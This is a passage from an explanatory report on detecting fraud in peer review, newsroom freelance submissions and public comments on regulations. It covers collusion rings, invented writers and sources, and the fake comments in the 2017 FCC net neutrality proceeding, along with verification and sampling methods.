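where w is how much the next round matters compared with this one, b is the value of receiving an inflated review, e is the effort of writing one, s is the expected punishment, c is the cost of using up a bid, and a is the chance that a bid wins the paper.

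If b is 100, e is 20, s is 10, c is 5 and a is 0.5, then w must be at least 0.4. If a language model cuts the effort e from 20 to 4, the threshold drops to 0.24, so less committed partners can keep a deal going. If e stays at 20 and the conference halves a, the threshold rises to 0.5.

Randomisation also makes it harder for colluders to check on each other. When a reviewer isn't assigned his partner's paper, the partner can't tell whether he bid and lost or never bid. The partner could end the arrangement after several such failures in a row, but waiting too long lets a reviewer who never bids keep collecting favours, and ending it too soon drops an honest accomplice who was unlucky.

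In the simulation, the most sophisticated colluders' bids succeeded 67% of the time without randomisation, and they could wait three to five rounds before giving up on a partner. With randomisation, their success rate fell to 31%. They then had to wait at least seven rounds to keep the risk of dropping an honest accomplice below 10%, but waiting more than five rounds would not deter cheating, so no waiting period could do both. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish the cap, since colluders who know about it have more reason to doubt each other.

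In the model, colluders calculate carefully, but some people return favours simply because they said they would. Colleagues who trust each other also have less need to check that favours are returned. The argument is therefore strongest for strangers, the case it was designed to explain, and gives less reason to expect randomisation to break up a ring like the one Littman described.

The simulated conference had 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. A reviewer who joined a two-person deal raised their paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded in the most sophisticated way, they pushed out 70 honest papers. The average quality of accepted papers barely changed, because the papers that swapped places were all close to the borderline, so organisers who looked only at overall quality would not notice the collusion. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because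 no conference publishes its bids and the researchers had to assume several values in their model.

### Looking for rings in the bids

If collusion begins with bidding, organisers might find rings by looking for groups who bid on one another's papers. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated conference where the colluders were known. AI agents given the profiles of 140 real researchers bid on and reviewed 100 invented papers, and 92 of these reviewers were also authors. In some versions everyone was honest, and in others about 18 or 47 of the authors formed rings of two or three and bid strongly on their partners' papers. The papers, profiles and assignment rules were the same in every version.

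Collusion raised the share of targeted papers that reached at least one ring member from under 30% to between 72% and 77%. Ring members scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. The assignment rule gave bids heavy weight and had no cap, so a conference with better defences should be less vulnerable.

Finding the rings was much harder. One method searched for the most tightly connected group in the network of positive bids. With 18 colluders present, it flagged 89 reviewers, of whom 16 (18%) were colluders, no better than picking at random from the 92 authors. Another method, which used only the strongest bids, was more accurate but missed most of the colluders. On average it flagged about four people, of whom three were colluders, and missed the other 15.

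Colluders who know about such methods can also hide. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* tested existing fraud-detection algorithms on two realistic sets of bids. According to Xing and Brian, most of these algorithms failed once colluders mixed their bids with genuine ones on similar papers. Xing and Brian's own tests allowed each detector to flag 5% of honest reviewers, or about 430 people at their simulated conference. At that rate, even a detector that caught all 450 colluders would be wrong about nearly half the people it flagged, and the detectors they tested caught far fewer.

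Abolishing reviewers' bids on papers would not solve the problem of collusion. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* found in 2024 that colluders can exploit the text-matching software used to assign reviewers even without bidding.

### Removing a group's reviews

Once the reviews are in, organisers can also measure how much a suspected group changed the result. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, delete the group's reviews and recalculate which papers the conference would accept. If members' papers do much worse without those reviews, the group may have been promoting its own work. Two further measures test whether the group lowered its competitors' scores and whether reviewers disagreed unusually often about its members' papers.

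Any group of reviewers affects some decisions, so the researchers compare the suspected group with 200 random groups of the same size, deleting each group's reviews in the same way. They flag the suspected group only if at most one random group has as large an effect, which is meant to keep the false positive rate below 1%.

They tried the test on 2,594 submissions and 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, after altering some scores to imitate collusion. With all three measures combined, the test detected many kinds of collusion almost every time once a ring had about 20 members. With the self-promotion measure alone, it needed about 50. The test is therefore promising against large rings, but the recruitment posts mostly offer deals between two people, whose effect on a whole conference is too small to notice.

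The low false positive rate also depends on how the researchers assigned reviews. ICLR doesn't reveal who reviewed each paper, so the researchers assigned reviews to reviewers at random, which left their honest reviewers without research communities that share tastes. At a real conference, specialists who admire the same kind of work could differ from the 200 random groups the test compares them with, without having done anything wrong.

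### Why honest specialists look like a ring

Eight people at a conference might work on the same obscure problem and each submit one paper about it. They would bid on one another's papers because they are interested and nobody else understands the work. The text-matching software would also rank them as the best reviewers. If each reviewed three of the other seven papers, chosen at random, about five pairs would review each other. They might also give higher scores than outsiders would, because they think the problem matters.

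When everyone in Zhou and colleagues' simulated conference was honest, 28% to 30% of the papers that rings would have targeted went to someone who would have been in the author's ring. These people had the right expertise. AAAI likewise acknowledges in its letter that reciprocal pairs can arise naturally in narrow fields.

The software can separate such pairs without accusing anyone. If it separates a pair by mistake, an honest specialist reviews a different paper and the author gets a slightly less expert reviewer. An accusation can do more harm, as AAAI's penalties for arranging reciprocal reviews range from rejecting papers to banning people for several years. A statistical flag isn't enough evidence for such penalties, particularly since rings are probably rare and, as with false accounts, most of those flagged may be honest.

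A flag is still a good reason to look further. The organisers can first ask an expert from outside the group to review the papers, which improves the decision even if nobody has cheated. They can read the suspicious reviews to see whether the comments support the scores, and check whether the same reviewers are equally generous to papers on the subject by authors outside the group. Comparing the group with specialists in other small fields, instead of with random reviewers, would also help.

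None of these checks proves that anyone made a deal. A group that is harsh on outsiders may honestly think the outsiders' work is worse. Messages arranging to trade bids are much stronger evidence. AAAI asks people who report collusion for specific evidence that it can examine in confidence. Organisers should let the accused reply, since screenshots of a private chat are easy to fake.

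## Newsrooms: checking freelance writers and quoted sources

A newsroom that buys a freelance article has to check both the writer and the people the writer quotes, because a fraudster can invent either. The editor may have only a few days and a few hundred dollars for the whole article.

### The Margaux Blanchard case

From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by "Margaux Blanchard". Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, traced them for Press Gazette, a trade publication about journalism:

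- Business Insider: two first-person essays, on working from home as a parent and on having a first child at 45
- SFGate, a Californian news site: a feature on Disneyland "superfans"
- Wired: couples who marry inside video games such as Minecraft
- Naked Politics, a site for young people: teenagers waiting for mental health care
- Index on Censorship: the difficulties of journalists in Guatemala
- Cone Magazine: streetwear brands that use print to build a following

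Most of the articles included quotes from named people whom Tobitt could not find. Wired's article quoted a 34-year-old wedding officiant in Chicago who seems not to exist. SFGate's quoted a Disneyland content creator described as having more than 100,000 followers, but the first person with that name in search results had 230.

Jacob Furedi, editor of Dispatch, a magazine of long reported features, alerted Press Gazette. In early August Blanchard had pitched him a piece about "Gravemont", a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT but was otherwise perfect for his magazine. He couldn't find the town online, so he asked how she had heard of it. She said that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together from public records requests and conversations with former trainees.

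That answer would explain away any lack of evidence, so Furedi asked to see the records requests. If she had made them, she could have forwarded them in a minute. She ignored the question and proposed a fee of about $670 for a story about a town that does not exist.

Wired had discovered Blanchard's deception in May, but only after publishing her story. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that she could not supply enough information for Wired's payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. Until then she had needed only an email account and plausible prose. A payments system requires details that a third party can check, such as a legal name and a bank account.

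The suspicious editor ran the article through two AI-text detectors, and both judged it likely to be human writing. Wired retracted it anyway after checking the details more closely and exchanging more emails with the writer. Detectors have done better in other cases. *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?* (Krichel, 2026) describes how Jimmy Thomson, editor-in-chief of Canada's National Observer, dropped a commissioned article after five detectors judged about 80% of the draft to be AI-generated. Editors can reasonably ask questions when a detector flags a text, but a clean result shouldn't reassure them.

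Wired said in its May notice only that the article did not meet its standards, so other editors had no warning about the author. Index on Censorship had an article by Blanchard in its latest issue when the story broke in August. One editor had rejected her after noticing she had pasted her name over the real authors' names on two scholarly papers. He said she might have fooled him if she had already had bylines in well-known publications. A notice that the newsroom could not confirm the author's identity would have helped him more than Wired's did, without accusing anybody of a crime.

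The outlets have disclosed little about what they changed. Wired admitted that the article had not received a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review, which first-time contributors should generally get. It said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Index on Censorship and Naked Politics said they were reviewing their processes. Business Insider removed 38 essays in all, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, and its editor-in-chief told staff that it had "bolstered" its verification.

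Simple checks would have caught some of those essays. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* describes an author who mentioned two daughters and a son in one essay and only "sons" four months later. A reverse image search showed that his family photograph came from another man's essay in a British newspaper. The Daily Beast's detection software did not classify the deleted essays as AI-written.

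### The impostor at Science

In June 2026 the news section of *Science* published an article about heartbeats and the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, a British science journalist who knew nothing about it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, an impostor had used Williams's published work as credentials and dealt with editors and quoted scientists only by email. *Science* paid for the article, then removed it in September.

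The impostor had also pitched *Nature*. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, reports that two experienced editors there, one of whom knew Williams personally, became suspicious only after several rounds of emails. One of them then contacted the real Williams. A message to an address on her own website would have exposed the impersonation on the first day.

Fact-checking might not have exposed the deception. The managing news editor of *Science* said "we were conned", but the published story was accurate, though Cutts notes that two of its quotes came from other writers' articles. If a fact-checker had asked the scientists whether they had answered questions from Caroline Williams, they could have truthfully said yes.

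### What earlier frauds show about method

Identity checks would not have caught some well-known fabricators. Stephen Glass at The New Republic, Jayson Blair at The New York Times and Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel all invented people or scenes, but they were real employees whose editors saw them at work.

The evidence that exposed Glass, Blair and Relotius came from sources other than the writers themselves. Glass fooled fact-checkers with forged notes and made a website for a software company he had invented. A reporter at another publication exposed him by looking for the company. Blair described places he had not visited, and his newspaper later used phone and expense records to show where he had been. Juan Moreno travelled to the United States and spoke to people in his colleague Relotius's stories.

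In 2020 reporters uncovered a network of invented opinion writers, some with computer-generated portraits, who had placed dozens of columns, many about the Middle East. An identity check would have exposed them, but a fact-check might not have, because an accurate column can still appear under a false name and serve a hidden interest. Newsrooms therefore need to check the writer and the story separately.

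### Checking a first-time contributor

In 2025 The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, used most of the necessary checks on a freelancer, "Victoria Goldiee". Its editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, looked into her after deciding to commission an article from her on private medicine. A doctor she had quoted had never heard of her, and editors at three Canadian publications did not believe she had written for them. On the phone, she told Hune-Brown that her assistant had interviewed the doctor. She hung up when he mentioned a professor who denied speaking to her for an earlier article.

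Hune-Brown came to believe that she was a real person, probably Nigerian, and at least one of her interviews was genuine. So she may have passed a check limited to whether she existed.

The table puts the steps in order. The times are rough estimates for a reported feature.

| Step | Editor's time | What it misses | How generated voice or video weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a live call about the pitch | 20 minutes | Well-prepared liars | The face and voice prove little, though the answers still help |
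| Reach the writer or a reference through contacts the editor finds | 10 minutes, then a wait | References who lie for a friend | Hardly at all, unless the editor uses a number the writer supplied |
| Ask past editors | 10 minutes each | Frauds those editors also missed | A past editor may know only a false face or voice |
| Collect payment and tax details before commissioning | 10 minutes | Anyone with a usable account | Only if the newsroom confirms the details by video |
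| Contact sources, then check notes, recordings and places | Two hours to a day | Real sources who spoke to an impostor | A recording no longer proves that an interview took place |

On a call with a freelance writer, the editor should ask about the subject of the pitch and about the place where the writer claims to be. Undark, a science magazine, persuaded a writer who had sent a clear pitch about a 1966 US military programme to speak by phone. She turned out to be very young, said she was in Pakistan, and didn't know the material in her pitch.

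The Markup (2026) interviewed a job candidate who claimed to live in Morrisville, North Carolina, and said it was freezing there on a day when the temperature was 82°F. The interviewer later sent a screenshot from the call to a publication that had employed someone of that name, and learned that it had hired a different person. A fraudster could defeat the screenshot check by swapping in the real person's face, but would still have to answer questions about the local weather correctly.

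Agreeing to appear on video is weak evidence that a writer is genuine. When Krichel asked to meet the sender of a suspicious pitch, a young man turned up, but his answer that he did not plan to speak to any sources counted against him. An honest writer with a poor connection may also have to switch from video to voice, as Goldiee did.

To check references, an editor can ask an unknown writer to name a former colleague or teacher, then find that person through an employer's directory. If the writer has a public record, the editor should contact the owner of that record, as *Nature* did with Williams.

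**Past editors** can reveal problems that a list of publications doesn't show. One of Goldiee's past editors had removed two articles that borrowed too heavily from other people's work, and said Hune-Brown was the third editor to ask about her in a couple of months. It also helps to ask past editors whether they ever met the writer or contacted any sources, because their publication may have checked nothing. Some publishers have invented writers. Brown Brothers Media, which runs several websites, admitted that until May 2026 it used bylines that did not identify real people.

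**Payment details** take little effort to check because the newsroom needs them anyway, but it usually asks for them too late. In April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press discovered that a columnist was invented when the name on an invoice didn't match the byline, but the column was already online. Real writers' details can also fail to match, because they may have changed their names, invoice through a company or live where bank transfers are difficult. The impostor at *Science* was paid, so matching details don't prove that a writer is real.

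An editor checking sources should first ask them whether they spoke to the writer, not whether the quote is right, because language models are good at producing what a known expert would probably say. Elaine Sutherland, a law professor whom Goldiee quoted, did not remember ever speaking to her but said the quote was "the sort of thing I might say". The editor who published the quote also found it plausible and saw nothing wrong.

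The editor also has to find sources' contact details independently. When The Grind, a Toronto magazine, asked writers about their sources in 2025, some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses. Fake details are harder to guard against when the sources are ordinary people, who may have no public contact details. Sophia Epstein, then an editor at Digital Frontier, started asking writers for identification from their interviewees, which helps but may scare off honest interviewees. The Local now asks all freelancers for annotated drafts, so that an editor can see where each claim comes from and what to check first.

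If the full procedure takes five hours and an editor's time costs $40 an hour, it costs $200, about what Business Insider pays for a personal essay. Few newsrooms will therefore do all of it for a cheap article. They can save time by contacting only some of the sources, as long as the editor chooses which ones. If a writer invented all six people in an article, contacting any one of them would reveal a problem. If the writer invented two of the six, contacting two at random would catch at least one 60% of the time.

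All of this is hardest on new writers. Neither Thomson nor Hune-Brown had made another open call for pitches by May 2026, and both were relying on writers they knew. Thomson would like a portal, perhaps run by the Canadian Association of Journalists, where writers could verify themselves once. Hune-Brown suggests getting to know young writers over coffee before they pitch, though he points out that Goldiee also introduced herself months before her first pitch.

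Checking sources is the fairest step for newcomers because it doesn't require a track record. An editor could assign an unknown writer a short local story with three sources the editor can phone, and rely less on references.

### Experts supplied to reporters

Staff reporters can also bring fake people into a newspaper by quoting them. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times in a few months, in outlets including Forbes, Vice and Tom's Guide. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) could find no sign of her practice, and her profiles all led back to a company selling paint-by-numbers kits. Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, removed her.

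Qwoted had banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts by July, according to *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026). Some appeared not to exist, and others used AI to write their answers or commented on subjects outside their expertise. The main motive is to get a link from a reputable news site, which improves a company's position in Google's results.

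The payment step is useless here because the expert asks for no money. A newsroom could instead reduce what companies gain from supplying experts by quoting those experts without linking to the companies. Before using a quote, the reporter should look for the person in a professional register or ring their workplace on a number found independently, which takes about ten minutes. Earlier quotes are poor evidence that an expert is genuine, as Nicolaou's 30 appearances show. A real therapist could pass this check and still give confident advice on mortgages, so the reporter also has to ask how the expert knows.

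### Letters and unsolicited opinion pieces

A newspaper can save time by checking only the letters it wants to print. If it receives 500 letters a week and prints 30, a three-minute call to each writer takes an hour and a half for the 30 and 25 hours for all 500. Where possible, the paper should call a number from its subscriber list or a directory, and ask what the letter argues and whether anyone supplied the text. A call won't catch people who lie about having written their own letter. A fraudster with voice software could also pose as several people on different numbers.

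Comparing submissions helps editors check whether freelancers are real. In January 2026 three editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, received almost identical pitches under different names within three minutes. Two of the senders then supplied the same portfolio, which carried yet another name.

The clearest recent measurements of AI writing cover opinion articles, not letters. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reports that a detector labelled 10 of 310 guest columns at three leading US newspapers as at least 80% AI-generated. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, about three of those ten would be mistakes. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that opinion pieces in the same three papers were 6.4 times as likely as their news articles to contain AI-generated text. Many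 of the flagged pieces were by prominent public figures.

AI text is weak evidence that a columnist is fake. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI for a column in The Wall Street Journal in August 2026. The paper's opinion editor defended it, saying the paper had known him for years and the argument was his own. That is a sound test of authorship, but famous people can pass it most easily.

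Editors should check an unknown columnist with a shorter version of the freelance procedure: a call, one independently found contact and, if there is a fee, payment details. They should also ask who else had a hand in the piece and whether anyone paid for it, since a real author can front for a campaign. After discovering that one of its columnists was invented, the Mississippi Free Press found more submissions from invented authors and pulled three columns it had planned to run. It now recruits more through local networks and favours Mississippi subjects, which makes fraud harder but leaves less room for honest outsiders.

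### Writers who need a pseudonym

A nurse who describes dangerous practices at her hospital may need to publish under another name. An editor can still verify her if the editor knows who she is and readers know the byline is a pseudonym. The article should leave out identifying details rather than replace them with false ones, and should not include an invented portrait or qualifications.

Fraudsters also use pen names as an excuse. When The Tyee asked the sender of one pitch why the portfolio carried a different name, he said he sometimes used a pen name. In 2023, after reporters found product reviews on Sports Illustrated's website credited to invented writers with AI-generated portraits, the publisher said an outside supplier had let its writers use pen names for privacy. A pseudonym is legitimate if, before publication, the writer discloses their identity to the editor and not just to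 a supplier.

Some of the usual steps could expose the nurse's identity. The editor shouldn't ring her hospital, or approach colleagues without her agreement. She could show her staff card and a recent payslip in person, since images of them could be generated, and the editor needn't keep copies. The newsroom should also restrict who sees her payment details, since an invoice can include her real name.

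If a contributor won't tell even the editor who she is, the newsroom can treat her account as a tip. A reporter can then look for records and other witnesses, and publish the confirmed parts under the reporter's own name.

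## Public comments: finding false names and weighing mass campaigns

US federal agencies have much less freedom than editors to turn away contributors they can't reach, because the law entitles anyone to comment on most new regulations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, called notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Most agencies collect comments through a shared website, Regulations.gov, but some, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), run their own systems.

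### Why an agency answers arguments

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) note in *DOCKET*, a study of ten years of federal rulemaking, that courts expect an agency to respond to significant comments and explain its rule, and have overturned rules that lacked an explanation. Suppose an engineer points out that a proposed safety limit rests on a faulty measurement, and a million people write that they dislike the limit. Because comments are not votes, the agency can answer the million people together, but it has to address the engineer's point specifically.

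Counting comments would also be a poor way to measure public opinion, even if every commenter were genuine. People choose whether to comment, and a group with money can recruit more commenters. A random survey of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of the public's view, but an estimate based on a million volunteered comments could be off by any amount.

The number of comments still matters somewhat. The law lets people submit "data, views, or arguments", and the Center for Progressive Reform argues that people's preferences are often relevant to an agency's choice. Tran and colleagues cite studies finding that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, but also other work finding that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

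A mass comment is one of many identical or nearly identical comments that people send as part of an organised campaign. A tenants' union can honestly give its members a letter to sign. A campaign becomes fraudulent if it uses people's names without their consent, and it becomes astroturfing if a paid or centrally run effort is presented as spontaneous public opinion. Agencies therefore need to know whether the named people agreed to comment, whether anyone has commented repeatedly under different names, and who organised the campaign, but they don't need commenters to be independent in the way that reviewers must be.

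How much a false name matters depends on how the agency uses the comment. A sound legal argument is still sound under an invented name, but a claim to have seen mould in forty flats is worth little unless the witness exists. A claim that 20,000 residents object is worthless if their names were used without their knowledge.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments. New York Attorney General Letitia James investigated them and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. The table combines figures from Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, and Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

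| Who sent them | False comments | Position | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working for a broadband industry campaign | More than 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people's, used without consent |
| A 19-year-old college student in California, using software | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal | False, many with foreign postal addresses |

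Most of the false comments on one side impersonated real people, while most on the other used invented names, so removing only one kind would have made the remaining count even more misleading.

An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 49 cents per false comment. Internal documents showed that it wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. The campaign relied on lead generators, which collect and sell people's contact details. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* describes how most of the recruiting was supposed to work. People who signed up for offers such as discounted children's films would also be invited to join the campaign, and the lead generator would submit comments for those who accepted.

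Nearly every lead generator made up the acceptances. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* follows one chain of contractors from the industry group's political consultancy to a second company and then to a small advertising firm. The firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records that hackers had stolen and posted online, and most of the rest from a list it had used in an earlier FCC proceeding.

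The consultancy later said its contractors had assured it that they checked names and addresses against public databases. A stolen record passes that check because the person exists and lives at the address, even if they never agreed to comment.

### How investigators traced the false comments

Some of the first evidence came from people who looked up their own or their relatives' names. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* reports that Sarah Reeves found a comment under her mother's name, dated more than a year after her mother died. Such searches were possible only because the FCC published commenters' names with their comments.

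The data scientist Jeff Kao then compared the texts and found 1.3 million comments that software had apparently built from one template by swapping words and phrases. He also estimated that 99.7% of the comments that were neither duplicates nor prewritten favoured keeping the rules. That figure doesn't measure public opinion either, because it excludes everyone who signed a form letter, including people who agreed with it.

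The FCC had let organisations submit comments in bulk, and its records helped to show who was responsible by linking many batches to the uploader's email address. BuzzFeed News checked the email addresses on 1.9 million comments uploaded by a consultancy called Media Bridge against known data breaches, and found 94% of them in a single breach. Media Bridge denied fraud and replied that most Americans appear in breached databases, so a high match rate is a sign of real people. But no other large uploader's addresses overlapped with that breach by more than 50%. In a spot check of 100 comments, the names and street addresses also matched the stolen file exactly, including an address with underscores in place of spaces.

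Almost all of the remaining 6% seemed to reuse names and addresses from about 100,000 comments on television set-top boxes a year earlier. The net neutrality comments included 99.9% of those names and addresses. No honest campaign could contact 100,000 people a year later and persuade nearly all of them to comment on a different subject.

Gizmodo reported that the state's investigators also obtained logs of automated submissions, probably from the FCC's inspector general. The FCC had refused to give BuzzFeed News its server logs.

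The FCC voted 3–2 along party lines to repeal the rules in December 2017, more than three years before James published her findings. Nobody can show that the false comments changed any commissioner's vote.

### What the firms paid

Three lead generators settled with James in 2021 for a total of $4.4 million. The largest, Fluent, paid $3.7 million, or about 77 cents for each of the roughly 4.8 million false comments it was responsible for. Three more firms settled for $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). One of them, Lead ID, had invented responses for 1.5 million people and paid $30,000, or two cents per person. Another, LCX, paid $500,000 after fabricating another 1.5 million responses for the net neutrality campaign and the responses behind about 900,000 comments to two other agencies.

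A two-cent penalty would hardly deter a firm that earned even five cents per comment. The 2021 settlements also required the firms to change how they run such campaigns, which may matter more to a company that wants to stay in business.

James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud and did not find that they had broken New York law, but she reported that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. A sponsor can therefore benefit from false comments while several layers of contractors separate it from the people who invent them. Agencies could reduce this problem by requiring bulk uploaders to name the sponsor, keep proof of each person's consent and show that a sample of it is genuine.

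### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

State and local bodies also take comments, and their members may be elected politicians who pay attention to how many they receive. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board received more than 20,000 opposing these rules, then rejected them 7–5.

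In 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. GovTech reprinted the article as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick and publicly took credit for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

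Despite that headline, it isn't clear that AI wrote anything. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using it in this campaign. An environmental campaigner quoted in the article did not believe him. But whether the named people consented matters more than who wrote the letters. Clevinger had earlier said that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about one in 25 sent a message, and the company should be able to show when and how each of them agreed.

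The district was also suspicious because several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick email address, and one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced the board. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered. But the comments' effect can't be separated from the effect of other pressures. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about costs.

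Campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura's article appeared in 2026. The district was considering a more thorough check of the comments and a secure website for submitting them.

Takemura also describes two similar cases. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. In a San Francisco Bay Area campaign that used a different company, Speak4, ten people named as opponents of air-quality rules said they had never sent the comments. The ten denials are good evidence that the campaign included false names, but they don't show how common false names were. Estimating that would require knowing how many people answered the reporters and how the reporters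 chose them.

### What five replies can show

The Southern California district contacted 172 of the people named on its comments to check whether the comments were genuine. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

Five replies are too few to conclude that 60% of the 20,000 comments, or about 12,000, were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false comments would run from about 15% to 95%, and any share in that range is reasonably compatible with what the district found. If the true share were 15%, three or more denials in five replies would happen about 3% of the time, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would happen about 2% of the time.

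The 167 people who didn't answer are a bigger problem, because they may differ from those who did. Someone angry about a stolen name may be more likely to reply, or someone who never heard of the campaign may delete the email as spam. The number of false comments could be anywhere from 3 of the 172 (2%), if everyone who didn't answer had sent theirs, to 170 (99%), if none of them had, so the district was right to call its check inconclusive.

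Unless the three people who denied commenting had forgotten, somebody used their names without permission. That is worth investigating however many other comments were genuine.

### A better sample

For a result with a margin of error of m, an agency needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

replies, where p is the share of false comments. The agency doesn't know p in advance, so it should use 0.5, which gives the largest answer. For a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96. A margin of five points would take about 384. The size of the campaign hardly matters, so 96 replies are as informative about two million comments as about 20,000.

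At the district's response rate, getting 96 replies would mean contacting about 3,300 people. If 58 of the 96 denied commenting, the estimate would be 60%. But about 3,200 people would not have replied, so the true share among everyone contacted could again be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

It is better to choose fewer people and try harder to reach them. Suppose an agency picks 150 names and gets answers from 100, of whom 60 deny commenting. The estimate is again 60%, with a margin of about ten points. The share of denials now ranges from 40% if none of the 50 people who didn't answer would have denied commenting to 73% if all of them would have. The agency can say with some confidence that a large share of the campaign was false. At half an hour per name, the work would take 75 hours, which is reasonable for a rule that affects millions of people.

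The agency could proceed as follows:

1. Sort the comments by campaign, and include those on the other side. A check on opponents alone would look partisan, and in 2017 both sides had millions of false comments.
2. Draw names from each group at random, instead of picking the ones that look suspicious.
3. Find contact details independently where possible, then try a letter, a phone call and an email. Whoever invented a comment may control the email address on it.
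4. Show people the comment and ask whether they sent it or allowed someone else to. Asking within days reduces the number who have forgotten.
5. Publish the number of people contacted, the replies and the denials, along with the range that the silent people leave open.

Sampling people who commented without a campaign also helps. If 5% of them also deny commenting, forgetfulness probably explains denials by a similar share of campaign commenters.

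An agency that only wants reassurance needs fewer replies. If 10% of a campaign's comments were false, 30 random replies would include at least one denial 96% of the time.

A sample estimates how much of a campaign is false but doesn't identify the false comments outside the sample. If the district had thrown out all 20,000 comments because three people denied sending theirs, it would also have discarded those of the two people who confirmed sending theirs. It could instead remove the three denied comments, refuse to rely on the total, and still answer the campaign's argument about costs.

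### Checks when a comment arrives

Agencies can check comments as they come in, as well as sampling them afterward. The 2017 docket is useful for testing what each check would have done.

| Check | What it could have stopped or exposed in 2017 | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Bot test, such as reCAPTCHA | Software filling in the web form | Bulk uploads, and software with a human helper |
| Email confirmation | Comments that used stolen email addresses | New or disposable inboxes |
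| Submission logs | Large batches from one sender | Senders who use many accounts and networks |
| Duplicate detection | Identical comments and simple templates | Comments that a language model rewrites one by one |

**Bot tests** ask the visitor to do something that is supposed to be hard for software. They make the crudest flooding harder, but one person can help a program past many of them. Spangher and colleagues did this for an innocent purpose, downloading comments from Regulations.gov. Their program operated a web browser and asked a human to solve the test whenever one appeared. A bot test on the web form also has no effect on files that a contractor uploads in bulk.

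**Email confirmation** would have been much more effective against the industry's campaign. The links would have gone to the owners of the stolen addresses, most of whom would presumably have ignored them or complained. It would have been less effective against nearly eight million identical comments supporting the rules, which used addresses from a website that generates fake ones. An agency can block known services of this kind, but a determined sender can set up new domains. An agency that requires email confirmation also needs another option for people without email, such as paper letters.

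**Submission logs** record when each comment arrived, from which network address and through which account. They remain useful even when the text of the comments has been reworded. A thousand comments from one address may come from a library or a union hall, though, so the agency should ask the sender before drawing conclusions. The logs can also identify a safety inspector who anonymously criticises her own agency, so the agency should restrict access to them and delete them once the deadline for challenging the rule has passed.

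None of these checks limits each person to one comment. Personhood credentials could do that without collecting names, but agencies would first need an issuer that nearly everyone could use.

### How AI defeats duplicate detection

Comparing every pair of 22 million comments would take about 242 trillion comparisons, so software uses a shortcut. Spangher and colleagues grouped similar comments with a method called MinHash. A typical version works like this.

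The software cuts each comment into overlapping runs of, say, three words. The similarity of two comments is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The sentence "I oppose the draft housing rule because it will raise rents" has nine three-word runs. If someone changes "oppose" to "reject", seven of the nine stay the same. The two versions have 11 distinct runs between them, so their similarity is 7 ÷ 11, or 64%.

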